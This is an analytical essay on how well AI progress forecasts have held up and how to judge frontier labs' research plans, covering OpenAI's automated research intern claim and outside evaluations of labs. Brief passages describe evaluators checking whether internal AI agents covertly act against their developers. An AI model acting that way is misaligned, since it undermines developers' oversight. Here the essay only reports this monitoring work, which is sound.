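Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose Dora and Evan forecast the same four events, and three of them happen. Dora gave each event a 90% chance, so she scores 0.01 on each of the three that happened and 0.81 on the one that didn't, for an average of 0.21. Evan gave each a 70% chance, so he scores 0.09 on each of the three and 0.49 on the fourth, for an average of 0.19. Both leaned the right way on the same three events, but Evan does slightly better because Dora was too sure about the fourth. If all four had happened, Dora would have done better, averaging 0.01 to Evan's 0.09.

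Four events are too few to judge anyone. Sarma and colleagues complain that too few forecasts in the AI field have also come due to check calibration, meaning whether the things forecasters call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Lab leaders also rarely give a probability, so for most of their predictions we can only check whether the thing happened and how late it was.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

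Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of progress up to October. Superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

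Many of the forecasts came from a panel called LEAP, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and skilled forecasters. Todd joined it in August 2025, so some of the forecasts in the review are Todd's own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
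| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
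| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, but both were still far too low. One reason was that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Another was a mistake about the shape of the curve. If ability grows exponentially, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so people who see the first rise and expect only another two points will greatly underestimate the next score.

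The misses are less independent than they look in the table. If AI progress speeds up once, every forecaster who expected the old speed will be wrong on every related question in the same direction, so the table may record one large surprise rather than five. Forecasters have learned from it, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in a LEAP survey from April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have more impact than they had the previous summer.

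Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months. That is a good record for forecasts about next year's models, but less reassuring for forecasts about superintelligence. If the same error applies, "two to three years" means anything from two to nine years.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their team's AI 2027 scenario and found that the quantities it forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75%. At 65%, a development forecast to take a year would take about 18 months, and the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario put in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That leap is still only a forecast, and the predictions that have done well so far come from the easier part of the scenario.

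Naam grades the same scenario much more harshly, using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the task lengths in AI 2027 were more than 110 times those Naam calculated for either company. A factor of 110 is nearly seven doublings, or about two years at METR's latest rate. The scenario could therefore be only slightly late on benchmarks and revenue but years late on office work, which matters more for automating research.

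Some predictions have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly good arguments that a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning might lead to an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, may have been too quick to concede that a forecast was too low. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast felt much too conservative. But METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is very close to the original guess, though the comparison is imperfect because METR now uses harder tasks.

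### Amodei on code and geniuses

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve (transcript in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The deadlines were therefore September 2025 at the latest for 90 percent and March 2026 for nearly all code.

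Fortune (2026) reviewed this forecast in January but described it as "up to 90%" within six to nine months, which is easier to meet than the original. It found the forecast largely true at Anthropic, where Claude had written almost all of a new product called Claude Cowork, but false elsewhere. At most other businesses, AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code.

Even the verdict on Anthropic was generous, because it covered one product rather than the whole company. Claude wrote a little over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026. Its share passed 90% in September, according to the company's stock market filing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). So the forecast came true at one company after 18 months instead of three to six, and it missed by a wide margin in the rest of the economy. Amodei also said that programmers would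 still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions, which has held up well.

Amodei also runs the company where this forecast came true. Anthropic can raise Claude's share of its code by telling its engineers to use Claude more, but nobody can bring about a breakthrough in continual learning just by telling engineers to.

Amodei's "country of geniuses" prediction is still pending. At the same event, he said that in two, three or maybe four years, which means between March 2027 and March 2029, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work. His confidence was "maybe 70 or 80 percent". In February 2026 he gave roughly even odds on one to three years, which is almost the same window, so his confidence had fallen by 20 or 30 points in eleven months. He may have been speaking loosely on one of the two occasions.

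Anthropic also gave an earlier date in a March 2025 submission to the White House. It expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, so this prediction can be checked within months. When an interviewer reminded Amodei of the 2026–27 date in January 2026, he answered that he didn't think it would be "that far off", according to a transcript at Versolexis. A month later he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is small for a forecast made in 2017, but it could halve or double the wait for an event two years away.

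### AGI by 2025 or 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which isn't a probability, though people usually quote the forecast as "AGI by 2027". His test is whether models can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The forecast hasn't come true yet, since most code changes at Google DeepMind still need repeated human guidance, but the deadline is 13 months away.

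Two months after the essay came out, Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* (Lawfare) that it rested on several leaps of faith, including the assumption that models can reason. Kannegieter wrote flatly that large language models can't, and cited test results as evidence. GPT-4 got less than 10% of answers right on arithmetic with numbers of five digits or more. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best model scored 43%, while people averaged 84%.

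This evidence went out of date quickly. That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC's puzzles, using a huge amount of compute, and the mathematics results of 2026 have made the general claim about reasoning very hard to defend. But Kannegieter concluded only that scale wouldn't deliver AGI in three years "without additional innovation", and many people would count the reinforcement learning used to train o3 to reason as an additional innovation. Kannegieter could therefore still be right about 2027 even if the claim about reasoning was wrong. Kannegieter also criticized Aschenbrenner for expecting researchers to overcome each obstacle without showing how, which is the same complaint that critics make about premise 4. In the case of reasoning, researchers overcame the obstacle within months.

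Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains the Grok models, has a worse record. In 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he posted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". AI Forecast Ledger marks the 2024 prediction as missed, and on any ordinary reading it was. In January 2026 he said it might happen by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. He keeps changing the date without becoming less confident, and he has never said how anyone would measure "smarter".

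### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus is the best-known sceptic of scaling, and his claims also need to be judged separately. In March 2022 he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", a title that was badly wrong as a forecast of progress. GPT-4 came out a year later, and almost everything in Todd's table has happened since.

Marcus describes his claim differently. In *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, written after the NeurIPS machine learning conference in late 2025, he says he had argued that scaling language models would never get us all the way to AGI, and he now writes, "It didn't." He had argued that the systems would never be reliable enough and would keep having trouble with facts, reasoning and unfamiliar cases. Most of the academics in the AAAI survey agreed that scaling alone wasn't enough, and the labs' move to reinforcement learning gives him some support.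 But his prediction had no end date, and he declared victory before anyone could know the result. Results on reasoning over the following year went heavily against him.

Marcus has also made claims that others could score. In 2022 he offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and a colleague would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he declined because he expected the same thing. Marcus was right about GPT-4, but because both men had expected the failures, the result couldn't help decide between their views. In May 2022 he made a more useful prediction, listing five things AI would not be able to do in 2029. They included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The list has a date and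 reasonably clear measures, and most lab leaders have not offered both.

Alexander replied to Marcus by giving a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, perhaps doing better than a ten-year-old. He had tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73%, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Although he was optimistic about scaling, and mostly right, he thought something was probably still missing. He gave only a 40% chance that AGI would need no further paradigm shift beyond the changes required to handle more than short pieces of text.

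### Mathematics

The sceptics' worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Alpöge and Claude's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November.

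Other forecasters did better, but still not well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% for December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who correctly predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

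Brier scores would be misleading here because they only allow a fair comparison between forecasts with the same deadline. The panel's 60% would score a respectable 0.16 and Todd's 7% a terrible 0.86, but the panel's forecast ran until 2040. An expert who said 60% by 2040 might well have said 5% by the end of 2027, which would score 0.90.

AI also improved very quickly at mathematics within 2026. In June, Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) reported that the best model had solved six or seven of ten research-level problems. By October, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. These results have also changed views about AI in other subjects, such as forecasting. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He suspected they were the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing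 insights near the edge of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew that explanation because of the mathematics results. He also judged AI forecasters to be close to the best human ones.

### Forecasts of the missing step

Almost all these successes were forecasts of how far known methods would get by a certain date. Todd's central claim in March 2025 was that pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute at run time and better software around the models would all keep producing gains through 2028, and so far they have. This is good evidence for premises 1 and 2, about the gains from scaling.

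Accurate predictions of test scores aren't automatically evidence for premise 4, because a forecaster can make them for ten years without learning anything about how long it takes to invent a method nobody has thought of. The relevant record is how often someone named a missing step and researchers then found it on time, and that record is very short. Reasoning is the one clear success, though Altman had set no deadline for it. Long-term memory and continual learning are still missing. OpenAI announced its automated research intern in the month it had set as a goal, but the company also decided what counted as one.

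Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from very few cases, shows how little this tells us. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, it puts the chance of success next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If we count only reasoning, there is one success in one attempt, and the rule gives 67%. If we also count memory and continual learning as failures, there is one success in three attempts, and the rule gives 40%. The second count is harsh, since researchers are still working on both. But more correct benchmark forecasts would not narrow the range, however many there were.

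Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having truly new insights, and many sceptics thought crossing that gap was the missing step. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small, and better versions of existing methods seem to have crossed it. This is more a reason to lower *m*, the probability that something is missing, than to raise *f*, the probability that someone finds it in time. If *g* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3, lowering *m* from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the chance of superintelligence from about 40% to 52%. How far to lower *m* depends on whether the rest of research is like mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

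Dwarkesh Patel has greatly shortened his estimate of the time until superintelligence. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published on November 13, 2026, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

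The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. His 20% forecast will score 0.04 if no explosion happens before 2029 and 0.64 if one does. Patel gave no probability, so nobody can score his prediction as exactly, though his first deadline falls at about the same time. Both could be right if AI matches the best researchers by the end of 2028 and no explosion follows.

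## How to tell a research plan from a promise

Nobody can score Patel's or Erdil's forecast before the end of 2028. But people can judge a lab's plan before its deadline by looking at what the lab has committed to and whether anyone would notice if the plan failed. Unlike a vague promise, a good plan gives outsiders something to watch and learn from as it unfolds, even if the plan later fails or the promise comes true.

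### Seven tests

A research plan should pass most of these tests:

1. The lab names the missing step. "Something is missing" fits every result, but "models can't learn on the job" tells researchers what to work on and everyone else what to look for.
2. It proposes a mechanism, meaning an account of how the work would produce that step. Without one, the plan is to spend money and wait.
3. Its early results bear on that step. Progress on easier problems can go on for years without touching the hard one, as with Dreyfus's monkey in the tree.
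4. Its milestones have dates. Without a date, failure looks the same as delay.
5. It fixes the measure beforehand. Suppose a lab tracks ten unrelated measures, and each has a 20% chance of looking good by luck. There is an 89% chance that at least one will, and the lab can report that one.
6. Someone outside the company checks the result. Staff who badly want a project to work can fool themselves without lying to anyone.
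7. The lab states a result that would make it change course. If no result would, the results aren't guiding the work.

The National Ignition Facility in California is a good example from fusion research. Its physicists use a giant laser to crush a pellet of hydrogen until it fuses. Their missing step was ignition, which a national panel had defined in 1997 as getting more fusion energy out of the pellet than the laser put in. They aimed to achieve it by 2012 and failed. The government had to explain the failure to Congress, and the managers changed the programme. In December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a 2.05-megajoule laser pulse. The result came ten years late, but it met the 1997 definition, so nobody could fairly accuse the physicists of making the test easier.

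Few papers about AI pass the last test, but *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) does. Ding and Wang argue that AI agents fail at long tasks partly because websites and business software behave unpredictably, and they list five open questions along with the null results (findings of no effect) that would force them to retract. Their argument suits their employer, Alibaba, because they think commercial supply platforms are unusually good places to train agents and Alibaba runs some of the largest. That is a reason for caution, but the list of null results at least gives critics a way to prove them wrong.

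### Heilmeier's questions and preregistration

Two older practices serve much the same purpose. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in the mid-1970s, asked anyone who wanted its money these questions. What are you trying to do, in plain words? How do people do it today, and what limits them? What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work? Who cares? What are the risks, how much will it cost and how long will it take? What are the midterm and final exams to check for success?

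When Heilmeier asked what limits current practice, he was close to asking for the missing step, and when he asked why a new approach would work, he was asking for a mechanism. His exams correspond to dated milestones with a fixed measure. He had less need to ask for an outside check or a reason to change course, because DARPA was the outsider and could stop funding the work. A frontier lab gets its money from customers and from investors who see little of the research, so it has to volunteer these commitments unless a law requires them.

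Heilmeier also asked about cost and risk, which the seven tests leave out. Passing the tests can show that a lab has a real plan for superintelligence, but not that it should carry the plan out. Asking good questions also doesn't guarantee that a project will succeed. Only a few years after Heilmeier left DARPA, the agency started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which fell short of its goals.

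Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want AI researchers to adopt preregistration, which is stricter about the measure because scientists have to name it before they see the data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials of heart disease treatments funded by a US health institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things about the trials may also have changed, but the drop from 57% to 8% suggests that many of the earlier successes depended on choosing the outcome after seeing the data.

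A lab can't preregister an invention, because it doesn't yet know which idea will work. It can preregister the exam.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's "automated research intern" is the best case to examine because its target date has passed. In October 2025, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that the company aimed to have the intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman described an intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and admitted that "we may totally fail at this goal". The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes the intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research. Neither description specifies a task length, a success rate or a test, so outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had met the goal.

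Part of a definition appeared the following spring. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), Pachocki said the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. A podcast host asked him how he would know when OpenAI had built one. According to The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he answered that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how precisely people have to specify the task. He expected people to supply the specific technical ideas in 2026, and didn't expect a system that anyone could simply tell to improve the models or solve alignment.

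On September 6, 2026, OpenAI declared the goal met. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In OpenAI's favor, it didn't shorten the few-days standard, which had been public for about six months. It had, however, dropped the GPUs from the definition. A bigger problem is that no version of the definition includes a minimum success rate or a limit on how much help the intern may have. A system could meet the definition whether it finished one few-day task in ten or nine in ten.

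OpenAI published a good deal of evidence with the declaration, but much of it measures activity instead of research:

| What OpenAI reported | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | Activity: how long agents run |
| More than $600 of AI use a day by the median researcher, and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Activity: spending, at the prices customers pay |
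| A record number of experiments per researcher | Activity, helped by more compute |
| Fewer questions in an internal support channel | Indirectly, whether agents solve routine problems |
| Higher success rates on delegated tasks | Research work, where the outcome is known |
| Human intervention in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Research work, and how much of it agents do alone |
| High-level planning still a minimal share of agents' output | Research direction, which OpenAI says people still set |

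*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) correctly explains that the first figure adds up agents' running time, including agents that work in parallel, and comes to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour day. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) misreads it as more than three days of research output for every human day. A researcher who leaves three agents running all day has used three agent-workdays, even if none of the agents made progress. 3.1 agent-workdays add 31% to what the researcher gets done if an agent-hour is worth six minutes of the researcher's time, and 310% if it is worth a full hour. OpenAI hasn't published a conversion rate, and it expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these metrics.

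The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and open-ended research probably produces more of those than debugging does.

The tasks in the intervention figure are also shorter than the ones in the definition. "4–8 hour" refers to human working time, so each task would take a person at most one working day. OpenAI's text gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of the shorter tasks but need help with half of those successes. They then complete 30% of the tasks alone, and the share would presumably be lower for longer ones.

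As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. The grade could still be right, and OpenAI included figures on planning and intervention that a company seeking only praise would have left out. METR's time horizon of 27 hours, more than three working days, also gives the claim some independent support. The claim is probably true if "can carry out" means succeeding about half the time on tasks with clear answers.

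We learn much less from it about the missing step. An intern works on problems that somebody else has chosen and defined, and in March Pachocki was still doing that part himself. According to The Decoder, he told MIT Technology Review that AI could do experiments over a weekend that would once have taken him a week of coding, but that he wouldn't let it "take the reins and design the whole thing".

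OpenAI could easily have let others check its claim. In October 2025, it could have announced that outside researchers would pick 100 tasks the following September, each two to five days long, and that the intern would have to complete at least 60 of them with no more than one human correction per task.

### Four labs against the seven tests

OpenAI still has time to do this for its 2028 goal. The table compares that goal with what three other labs have published about the route to superintelligence.

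| Test | OpenAI's automated researcher | Anthropic's account of self-improvement | Google DeepMind's published position | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing step | Yes: long, open-ended work without supervision | Yes: research judgment | Yes: continual learning and several others | Yes: generalization |
| Proposes a mechanism | In part: teaching models to judge partial progress | In part: more automation, and judgment may come with better models | Several lines of research, with no choice among them | Secret |
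| Has early results on that step | Few | Some: the next-step experiment | None in *From AGI to ASI* | None published |
| Dates its milestones | Yes: March 2028 | No company date; Clark gives over 60% by the end of 2028 | AGI in 2028–2029, according to Hassabis, with no dated steps before it | No: Sutskever's range is 5 to 20 years |
| Fixes the measure | No | In part: a threshold for faster research in its safety policy | In part: the Einstein Test, for AGI only | No |
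| Has an outside check | Not of this goal | Yes, with heavy redactions | Only a pilot on a different question | None known |
| Says what would change its course | For safety only | For safety only | For safety only | No |

OpenAI has explained more of its mechanism than its critics might expect. In the podcast interview, Pachocki argued that very long tasks and tasks without clear answers are hard for the same reason. A computer can check the answer to a year-long mathematics problem, but that check doesn't show the model what to do on the first day. The model therefore has to learn to judge partial progress, and he thinks pretraining already gives models some sense of what good unfinished work looks like. He also said that OpenAI is building continual learning, mostly by training models to learn better from their context. Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI warned in Heaven's article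 that errors compound when a system chains many tasks together. That is a real difficulty for OpenAI's approach, but the approach is more than a promise because it is specific enough to criticize.

The weakest part of OpenAI's 2028 goal is its definition. In October 2025 Altman said the aim was to have a true automated researcher "and define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. Descriptions published since then disagree about who would direct the research. Heaven describes a whole research lab in a data center, with people setting the goals, while Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions. Only Kahn's version would need the research judgment that Anthropic worries about, so OpenAI could declare success in March 2028 with a system that leaves the hardest part to people.

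Anthropic has the best early results because its next-step experiment tested research judgment directly, although its researchers, at their best, still did better than the models. Google DeepMind has published the fullest list of what is missing and what might go wrong, but its survey of possible routes doesn't commit the company to any of them. DeepMind deserves credit for reporting that AI hadn't sped up its research overall, because a company trying to sell the idea of an intelligence explosion would have been tempted to leave that out.

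No lab fully passes the last test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said they would slow down or add safeguards if their systems became too dangerous. Pachocki goes further than most. In an essay Kahn describes, he wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common. These are commitments about what to do if the route works too well. Neither Pachocki nor any of the three labs has said what would convince them that the route doesn't work, such as three more generations of models with no improvement in research judgment.

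### The case for secrecy

Safe Superintelligence has the emptiest column, but its plan may be the best of the four. Sutskever keeps his ideas about generalization secret, so outsiders can't tell whether he has a brilliant mechanism, a bad one, or none. His investors have to judge this too, probably with a little more information.

Labs that publish a lot also withhold information. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have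 told readers more. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

Labs still have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information relevant to the company's safety work would help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment were also meant to avoid speeding up other developers. Anyone who fears a race to superintelligence should take this seriously, because a full explanation of how a lab doubled the speed of its research would show its rivals how to do the same. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

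A lab that works in secret should still commit to a plan in advance. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, so that when he revealed the solution two years later he could prove he had already known it. A lab could do the same with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document that reveals nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters a letter. Safe Superintelligence could write down its method, the results it expects and the dates, publish the fingerprint now and release the document in 2030. It could cheat by publishing fingerprints of fifty different predictions and releasing only the one that came true, so someone would need to track how many it had published. A lab could also show the plan to outside assessors.

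### Who checks from outside

Outside checking has improved quickly. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR examine their most capable internal models for a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR used the study to assess whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers, not whether anyone had found the missing step.

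On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings but can't veto its conclusions.

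METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what such access can produce. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because it tunes them less to benchmarks.

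METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of twice that pace. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR's assessment is good evidence that the research loop is working at Anthropic, but it can't show whether Claude is learning to choose what to research.

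METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, which is a good sign of independence. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September Altman pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic had. On November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out most of their assignments:

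- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The limits on publication differ, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states its own clearly. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI must approve each person and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce says the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-level access. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact nonpublic information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version will go to the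 safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers will at least know where information is missing.

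Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge, and the safety researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. For the missing step, the subject of the assessments matters more than the access. All four cover alignment and safeguards, which is sensible because the urgent dangers are there. As a result, though, nobody outside OpenAI has the job of checking whether the research intern does what the company claims, or of designing the test for the automated researcher.

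### What would count as finding it

The most useful test would be a blind comparison of research choices. A researcher and an AI would each write a one-page proposal for what to do next on the same unfinished project. The lab would carry out both proposals with the same budget, and judges who didn't know which was the AI's would compare the results. Unlike Anthropic's next-step experiment, this would show what happens when someone follows the AI's advice.

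If the AI's choices really are better 60% of the time, about 200 pairs of small projects would give the lab an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At $25,000 for each of the 400 projects, the comparison would cost $10 million, less than Anthropic took in every 90 minutes in the third quarter. It wouldn't test judgments whose results take years to appear, so a win for the AI would be strong evidence of research judgment but wouldn't prove that AI could invent the next transformer.

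Other observations would also count in favor of the missing step having been found:

- A model spends six months in one job and gets much better at it, in a job where nobody writes much down.
- Rival labs adopt a basic new method that an AI proposed, because it works better than their own.
- People intervene less in research tasks of several days, even as their instructions get vaguer.

And some would count against it:

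- The time horizon grows tenfold, but AI's record in blind comparisons stays flat.
- Agents' running time keeps multiplying while the pace of progress that METR measures falls back toward its old rate.
- March 2028 arrives and people still choose the research questions, whatever name OpenAI gives the system.

Gear Live suggests watching whether OpenAI's models improve faster than they used to. That would be a good test of whether AI speeds up research, but Anthropic already seems to have passed it while people still set the direction. A lab could double its pace again and still depend on a few dozen researchers to decide what is worth trying.
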